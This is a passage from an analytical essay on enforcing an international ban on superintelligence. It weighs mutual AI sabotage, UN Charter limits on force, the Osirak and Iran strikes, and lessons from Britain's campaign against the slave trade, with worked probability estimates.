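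Suppose, for illustration, that a government values winning the race at 10 and the attempt costs it 1. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, the attempt is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 1. Giving up is worth 0, so the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time. If the saboteur also threatens a penalty of 5 whenever sabotage succeeds, the attempt stops being worthwhile at 60 percent. So unless sabotage is almost certain to work, the saboteur has to threaten something besides the project to deter the attempt. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and warns that threats against other targets make a wider war more likely.

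Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined state. The state would have to divert resources to protecting its project, and refusing all talks while doing so would show others how dangerous its intentions were. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is a weaker claim than that no one would dare to try.

They also want states to leave their AI projects open to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres far from cities so that attacks would kill fewer people, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But companies have other reasons to improve their security, such as preventing the theft of their models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles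 would remain, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

### Believing the threat

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim can deter the saboteur. American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and doubts that any threat of sabotage short of nuclear weapons is credible.

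Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes would change once governments understood the stakes, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, a bid for total dominance is an aggressive act, so sabotaging it is self-defence. A state could also start with small attacks to show that it was serious before it did anything drastic.

How seriously a state would consider sabotage or military strikes depends on what it fears. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that advanced AI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. An attacker could not rehearse the destruction of a whole nuclear arsenal, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind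 in AI can still protect itself and has less need for sabotage. But Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if nobody could carry one out.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates that if the United States were in the lead, there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

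By the same figures, the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent. That outcome would not always mean a major war, but its probability is uncomfortably close to the chance of success. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and the steps affect one another, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight.

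RAND researchers have proposed ways to reduce the temptation to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, while Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience is nearly the opposite of leaving data centres exposed. It would make an attack less rewarding, but would also protect a project that other countries had good reason to fear.

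### Force in defence of a ban

Under MAIM, each power uses sabotage to protect its own position. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want force used to enforce a rule that everyone must obey. In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an article on the book's website, argues that refusals would be rare because any government that understood the danger would want a ban for its own survival. A leader who still disagreed would face a coalition of great powers that had promised to treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. That warning should be clear enough to make an attack unnecessary. If a state continued anyway, the article would accept limited military action, and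 even war if that state chose to escalate.

Under *Article XII* of the draft treaty on the website, attacks must stop when inspectors certify that the banned work has ended, when the target gives up or destroys the relevant chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

This plan answers some of the criticisms of MAIM. The attackers would be under the same limits as the target, so they could more plausibly deny trying to win a race. The limits would also apply to chips and training runs, long before AI systems could design their own successors.

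The main objection to a strike is that the target might have nuclear weapons, so attacking it could cause the kind of catastrophe that the ban is meant to prevent. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website includes a note that creating one superintelligence would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

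If the two disasters are equally bad, the case for a strike depends on their probabilities. Suppose a strike would cut the chance that a project succeeds from 60 percent to 30 percent:

| Chance that a finished superintelligence kills everyone | Reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 95% | 28.5 percentage points |
| 50% | 15 percentage points |
| 5% | 1.5 percentage points |

If the strike carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, it would be worthwhile in the first two rows but not in the third. Some people would survive a nuclear war, so someone who thinks extinction is much worse would accept a higher risk. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that building superintelligence now would be straightforward suicide, so their position is consistent. But they also say a reckless government might go ahead if it put the danger at 5 percent. A coalition member that shared this estimate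 would have little reason to join an attack on a nuclear power.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. The ban on threats matters because MAIM relies on them. The two exceptions are self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, a law review article, observes that governments now very rarely offer any other justification for using force.

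Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers think a state may also act when an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from the Caroline, an American steamer that British forces from Canada destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State who later negotiated the 1842 treaty on slave trade patrols, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

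A training run does not meet that test, because nobody has ordered an attack and other governments may have months to deliberate. Some lawyers and governments prefer a broader test, under which a threat is imminent if the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop it. This test suits superintelligence better than nuclear weapons, since a government that builds a bomb still has to decide to use it, while an AI system out of human control might do harm without any such decision. But the broader test would also let a state attack based on a forecast. And if the danger is an accident, the developer is not planning an attack, so it is doubtful that the law of self-defence applies at all.

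Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. Lawyers generally look at its effects, so a worm that wrecks machines may count as a use of force, while one that corrupts a file probably does not. The second worm could still break the law by violating the other state's sovereignty.

The draft treaty cannot remove these limits, because Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty.

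The Security Council could authorise force if it found that an AI project threatened international peace. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council could therefore act against a smaller country that no permanent member protected, but not against the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI.

International lawyers are beginning to address these questions. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton 2026) responds to company leaders' warnings by calling for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on the blog Future of Citizenship, asks how the law applies to using force to stop rogue AI.

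### Iraq in 1981

States have bombed nuclear programmes without the UN Security Council's permission. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel said it had acted in self-defence. The Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, with even the United States voting in favour, but imposed no sanctions.

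Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so the strike closed one route to a bomb. How much time this gained is unclear, because international inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard for Iraq to divert plutonium unnoticed. Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack had forced Iraq onto a slower technical path but had also set off a covert weapons programme that did not exist before. A decade after the strike, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

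### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025 and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The attacks did severe damage. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. These estimates are partly compatible, because a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it rebuilds an enrichment industry.

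After the strikes on its nuclear programme, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar and then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The strikes set back the programme but made it harder to monitor. An attack on an AI project could have a similar result, since copies of a model are much easier to hide than uranium.

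Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban on AI. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign that killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit extensive military infrastructure. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the campaign is part of a deliberate American pattern of treating the international ban on the use of force as optional. Because the 2026 campaign went far beyond nuclear sites, it is a poor test of what a limited strike can do.

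The campaign also shows that strikes based on bad intelligence can kill civilians. One strike reportedly killed nearly a hundred children at a girls' primary school in Minab, according to the Center for International Policy. According to press reports citing American officials, outdated intelligence was among the failings that led to the strike. A government trying to tell a secret training site from an ordinary data centre could make the same kind of mistake.

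Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, just as Brazil had no navy that could resist the British warships in its ports in 1850. Attacking a nuclear power would be much riskier, especially if the attacker had to strike repeatedly. If each strike delayed a project by two years, enforcing a twenty-year ban against a determined state would take ten strikes. If each strike carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The target might give up earlier, or protect its next project so well that no strike could reach it.

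In early March, during the 2026 war, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The sites served ordinary cloud customers and were not known to house frontier AI projects. The damage supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that large data centres are easy to hit. But Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, and an AI developer with spare chips elsewhere could move its work too.

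## How enforcement against slave ships compares with enforcement against AI projects

A government enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have some tools that Britain lacked, such as control over chips, but it would have less time and less room for error. The table compares the two cases on six points.

| | Slave trade | AI | Where enforcement is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and visibility of targets | Thousands of voyages, spread over an ocean | Few large data centres, many small clusters | AI for large projects, slave trade for small ones |
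| Narrow points in supply | None for ships or equipment | A handful of chip factories | AI |
| Enforcer's lead over its rivals | The world's largest navy | Two close rivals, both with nuclear weapons | Slave trade, unless the rivals cooperate |
| Who polices in the end | Brazil and Spain | Whichever state hosts the chips | Slave trade, slightly |
| Enforcer's motive and sacrifice | A moral cause, at the cost of a profitable trade | Its own survival, at the cost of a growing industry | Unclear |
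| Time available | Sixty years | Perhaps months | Slave trade |

### Targets and supplies

Perhaps 8,600 slave ships sailed during the campaign, or about 140 a year, and the navy had to find each one at sea. A ban on large training runs would have far fewer targets. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of MIRI's draft, that companies usually announce their largest data centres. Small clusters are much harder to find.

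Once a patrol had found them, slave ships were easier to judge than AI projects are. Any captives aboard made a ship's purpose clear, whereas a data centre training a banned model looks from outside like one serving customers.

An AI ban's greatest advantage over slave trade suppression is that supply is easier to control. Anyone with a ship, some planks and enough food could fit out a slaver, so Britain had no scarce input to cut off. By contrast, Scher estimates that about three factories make nearly all the processors for AI chips, though he calls this speculative. Inspectors at those factories could count the new processors as they left.

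So far the controls on chips have leaked badly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At one kilowatt per chip, that is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, more than ten times the median estimate of what smugglers brought in during 2024. Together they could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two days. But the United States has no inspectors counting chips at the factories and has repeatedly changed the rules on which ones China may buy, so a ban with inspectors in the factories should leak less.

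By the 1840s nearly all the captives in the slave trade were going to Brazil or Cuba, and the trade ended when the authorities there closed the market. A trained model doesn't depend on a few destinations in this way, because people can copy it or use it from anywhere.

### Power over rivals

Britain could coerce Portugal and Brazil, but not France or the United States. China matters most to an American government enforcing an AI ban, and it is more like France than Brazil in how hard it would be to coerce.

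The United States has a large lead in computing power. It has received 72 percent of the AI computing capacity installed since 2022, and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This lead gives the United States bargaining power, but doesn't let it give orders to a nuclear power.

Enforcement would be very different if the two countries enforced a ban together. Between them they host more than four-fifths of that capacity, and most other states depend on one or both of them for trade or protection. Britain never had a comparable partner; the closest was the French squadron of 1845, which policed only French ships.

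### Control on the ground

Britain depended on Brazilian and Spanish officials to stop slave ships from landing captives. An AI ban would depend on local officials even more, because data centres are on some state's territory, not on the high seas, where a foreign patrol could act alone.

Scher accepts this. Governments would order people to report their chips, and he expects most owners to obey. The draft he described set the threshold at eight H100s, worth $200,000 to $300,000, so nearly all the owners affected would be companies, and a company that cheated would have to worry about whistleblowers. But the United States would also need to know whether China's government had made its citizens comply, which he admits is hard to check.

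Officials could supervise a few hundred large buildings more easily than Brazil could watch its coast. But Brazil's slave traders were private businessmen, many of them foreigners, so the government could turn against them once it decided to. A government that sees AI as the key to its security might be funding the project itself, in which case outsiders would be asking it to police its own project.

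### What the enforcer gives up

Britain left the slave trade before it asked others to. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort, including lost trade, cost it about 1.8 percent of national income a year. The United States would also have to stop first, or at the same time as everyone else, and would give up a large and growing industry. Scher compares AI with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments restricted in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion then, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion when he spoke.

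Those two numbers exaggerate the gap because one is a year's sales and the other is a company's share price. Scher guesses that AI is about thirty times as large. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, thirteen times the CFC figure, and they have grown since. A ban would remove much of the reason to buy new chips, but some sales would continue because people could keep using existing models.

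A government that believed superintelligence could kill its own citizens would have a much stronger reason to act than Britain had, since foreign slave ships did not endanger Britain. But that belief might not last. Each captured slave ship gave the British public new evidence of what they were fighting, whereas under a successful AI ban there would be no disaster to see. After ten years without one, voters might well conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

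Other states would also question the enforcer's motive. French politicians suspected that British searches were a cover for commercial spying, even though Britain had given up its own slave trade. A country with seven times China's share of new computing capacity would find it harder to convince China that a freeze was not meant to preserve its own lead.

### When one failure is enough

The two cases differ most in what happens when enforcement partly fails. Suppose five slave ships carry 400 people each, and the navy has a 90% chance of stopping each ship. On average, it frees 1,800 of the 2,000 captives. The ships that get through do terrible harm, but they do not undo the good done by stopping the others.

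Suppose that five projects try to build superintelligence, and that any one of them would defeat the ban by succeeding. If the enforcer stops each with probability 0.9, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it stops all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. That leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one project succeeds and defeats the ban. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all five, the enforcer would need to stop each with probability 0.95^(1/5), or about 0.99.

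| Number of projects | Chance of stopping all, at 0.9 each | Chance of stopping all, at 0.99 each | Probability needed per project for 0.95 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.997 |

The Royal Navy stopped a little under one slave voyage in five. At a rate of 0.2, the chance of stopping all of five AI projects would be about 1 in 3,000. Britain's patrols were a modest success by their own standard, but the same rate would be useless if every project had to be stopped.

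Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that there would be few projects to stop, because very few organisations could assemble the chips for a frontier training run in secret. If enforcers had a 90 percent chance of stopping each project, their chance of stopping them all would be 0.59 with five projects and 0.81 with two. Enforcement would also deter some projects from starting. Going by the slave trader Canot's accounts, a voyage stopped being worthwhile once the risk of capture passed about two-thirds, so a 90 percent risk would have kept nearly all slavers in port. Investors would be just as reluctant to put billions of dollars into a data centre they had a 90 percent chance of losing, though a government that feared for its survival might try anyway.

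The risks of detection are also linked, because enforcers would use the same satellites, chip records and informers to look for every project. Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that this system works well and catches each project with probability 0.99, and a 15 percent chance that it works badly and catches each with probability 0.39. Any single project still has a 0.9 chance of being caught, but the chance of catching all five projects is 0.85 × 0.99⁵ + 0.15 × 0.39⁵, or about 0.81, compared with about 0.59 if the risks were independent. Most of the failures happen together, when the system works badly, so there is a better chance that no project escapes. That is an advantage if one escape is as bad as five. Linked risks would not have changed the average number of captives the navy freed.

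A project that escaped enforcement might not cause disaster either. If a finished superintelligence had a 50 percent chance of being harmless, each of the five projects would carry a 5 percent risk of disaster instead of 10 percent, and the chance of avoiding disaster from all five would be 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

Delay matters most, because a ban that eventually fails can still do a lot of good. Suppose that without a ban there is a 50 percent chance each year that someone builds superintelligence, and that an imperfect ban cuts this to 10 percent. The average wait grows from two years to ten. If researchers need ten years to learn how to control such a system, the chance that they get them rises from about 0.1 percent to 35 percent. The ban is therefore more like the naval patrols than the calculation for five projects suggests, since each extra year is worth having whatever happens later.

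These replies weaken the objection considerably, but they depend on the number of capable builders staying small. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year. A ban would slow this by stopping the frontier from moving, and limits on research would slow it further. If better methods kept spreading anyway, two possible projects could become twenty, and a 90 percent chance of catching each one would leave only a 12 percent chance of catching them all. An enforcer would therefore gain more by keeping chips scarce, so that few projects started, than by getting slightly better at finding them.

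### Sixty years against a few months

Britain had time to learn from its mistakes. It spent decades closing the gaps in its treaties, but the delay did not in itself make the slave trade harder to stop.

AI developers are much closer together in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies sell access to but keep private. It takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the day a closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

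The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that the leading open model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with other models, a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

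These figures compare types of model rather than countries, although the leading open models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the difference in performance at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026), but even a small difference in test scores can take months to close. All of these measures exclude unreleased models, so the true American lead may be longer.

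The sixty-year campaign against the slave trade can't be compared directly with the 93-day gap in AI, which is roughly how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. After that, the follower would have to make its own discoveries, without American models to learn from and with far fewer chips. Nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. The gap is better read as the time an enforcer would have to get its controls working before it lost the advantage of being ahead.

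Enforcement could also have taken far less than sixty years. Brazil passed its law less than three months after British warships began regularly entering its ports. Most of the earlier delay came from weak treaties, and an AI ban could avoid some of that delay by starting with strong rules. But its drafters would have to find gaps in the rules in advance, because they could not expect to have a decade to fix each one.

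### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons offer a useful check on the comparison, since they are also a danger to the states doing the enforcing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It accepted five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and bound all other members not to build the bomb. Five more states have acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty or after leaving it:

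| State | Relation to the treaty | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Probably since about 1967, never confirmed |
| India | Never joined | First test in 1974, weapons tests in 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tests in 1998 |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built six, dismantled them before joining |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | First test in 2006 |

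Nuclear weapons have spread much less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many states never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally's. But apart from the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, no state is known to have tested a nuclear weapon while it was a member.

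By the standard of the last calculation, however, the record would be five failures, even though about 97 percent of the world's nearly 200 countries either never built a bomb or were already among the five accepted powers. The world has survived these failures because a new nuclear state can be deterred. It is much less certain that anyone could deter a superintelligence.

Penalties also faded once a state had succeeded. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on India within a few years of the 1998 nuclear tests, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell India civilian technology. A government considering a secret AI project could conclude that it only has to endure the pressure until it finishes.

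The enforcers were also unreliable. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues describe how the United States, the deal's main sponsor, withdrew in 2018 although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and how Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the limits. Britain, by contrast, kept up its campaign against the slave trade through many changes of government.

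Iran may become the second state to leave the treaty. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported the debate on 13 November. Ten days later, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026), the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said it was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided. Iran has talked about leaving for years and may again stay in. If it leaves, the American and Israeli strikes will probably be part of the reason.

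In several ways, AI resembles nuclear weapons more closely than it resembles the slave trade. AI and nuclear weapons both depend on scarce physical inputs that inspectors can count, and both involve rivals who could destroy each other. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered states help with nuclear power in return for not building weapons, much as MIRI's draft agreement offers members supervised access to AI.

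In other ways the slave trade is a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are. Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI and can make a great deal of money from it. AI's dangerous and beneficial uses are also harder to separate, since the abilities that make a model more dangerous also make it more useful. The nuclear treaty let its main enforcers keep their weapons, but a ban on superintelligence would require its enforcers to give up what they denied to others, as Britain gave up the slave trade in 1807.

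Scher argues that an uncontrolled superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would give its builders no advantage, because it would kill them along with everyone else. A state that believed this would have no reason to cheat on an AI ban, but not every state would believe it.

### The case against historical analogies

Some scholars think comparisons like these do more harm than good. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided to send troops to Vietnam in 1965. Many reasoned from the Korean War, in which the United States had prevented a communist takeover of South Korea. George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned that South Vietnam was not Korea and that the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he lost the argument. Khong found that policymakers tend to choose analogies for their surface similarities and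 then keep them even when the evidence contradicts them.

The history of slave trade suppression could be used selectively in arguments about AI. Supporters of a ban can cite Brazil in 1850, while opponents can cite the decades of failure before it. MacMillan made a similar complaint about modern advocates of military intervention. Choosing the slave trade as the comparison also makes enforcement look more promising, because that campaign eventually succeeded. A comparison with the long international effort to suppress illegal drugs, which has had treaties, patrols and far more money, would suggest a much gloomier conclusion.

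This is a good reason not to use history to estimate odds. A government cannot work out its chance of finding a hidden data centre from the number of slave ships captured. Scher uses precedents in a more limited way, citing arms control treaties to show that regulating a dangerous technology is not a crazy idea. He warns his audience not to conclude that it would be easy.

Knowing how slavers evaded enforcement can also help officials anticipate evasion today. Slavers changed flags when the one they flew became unsafe, much as Chinese companies began renting chips abroad when they could not import them. An official who knew the earlier case might have written a rule on rented chips before November 2026, although that case did not prove that companies would do this.
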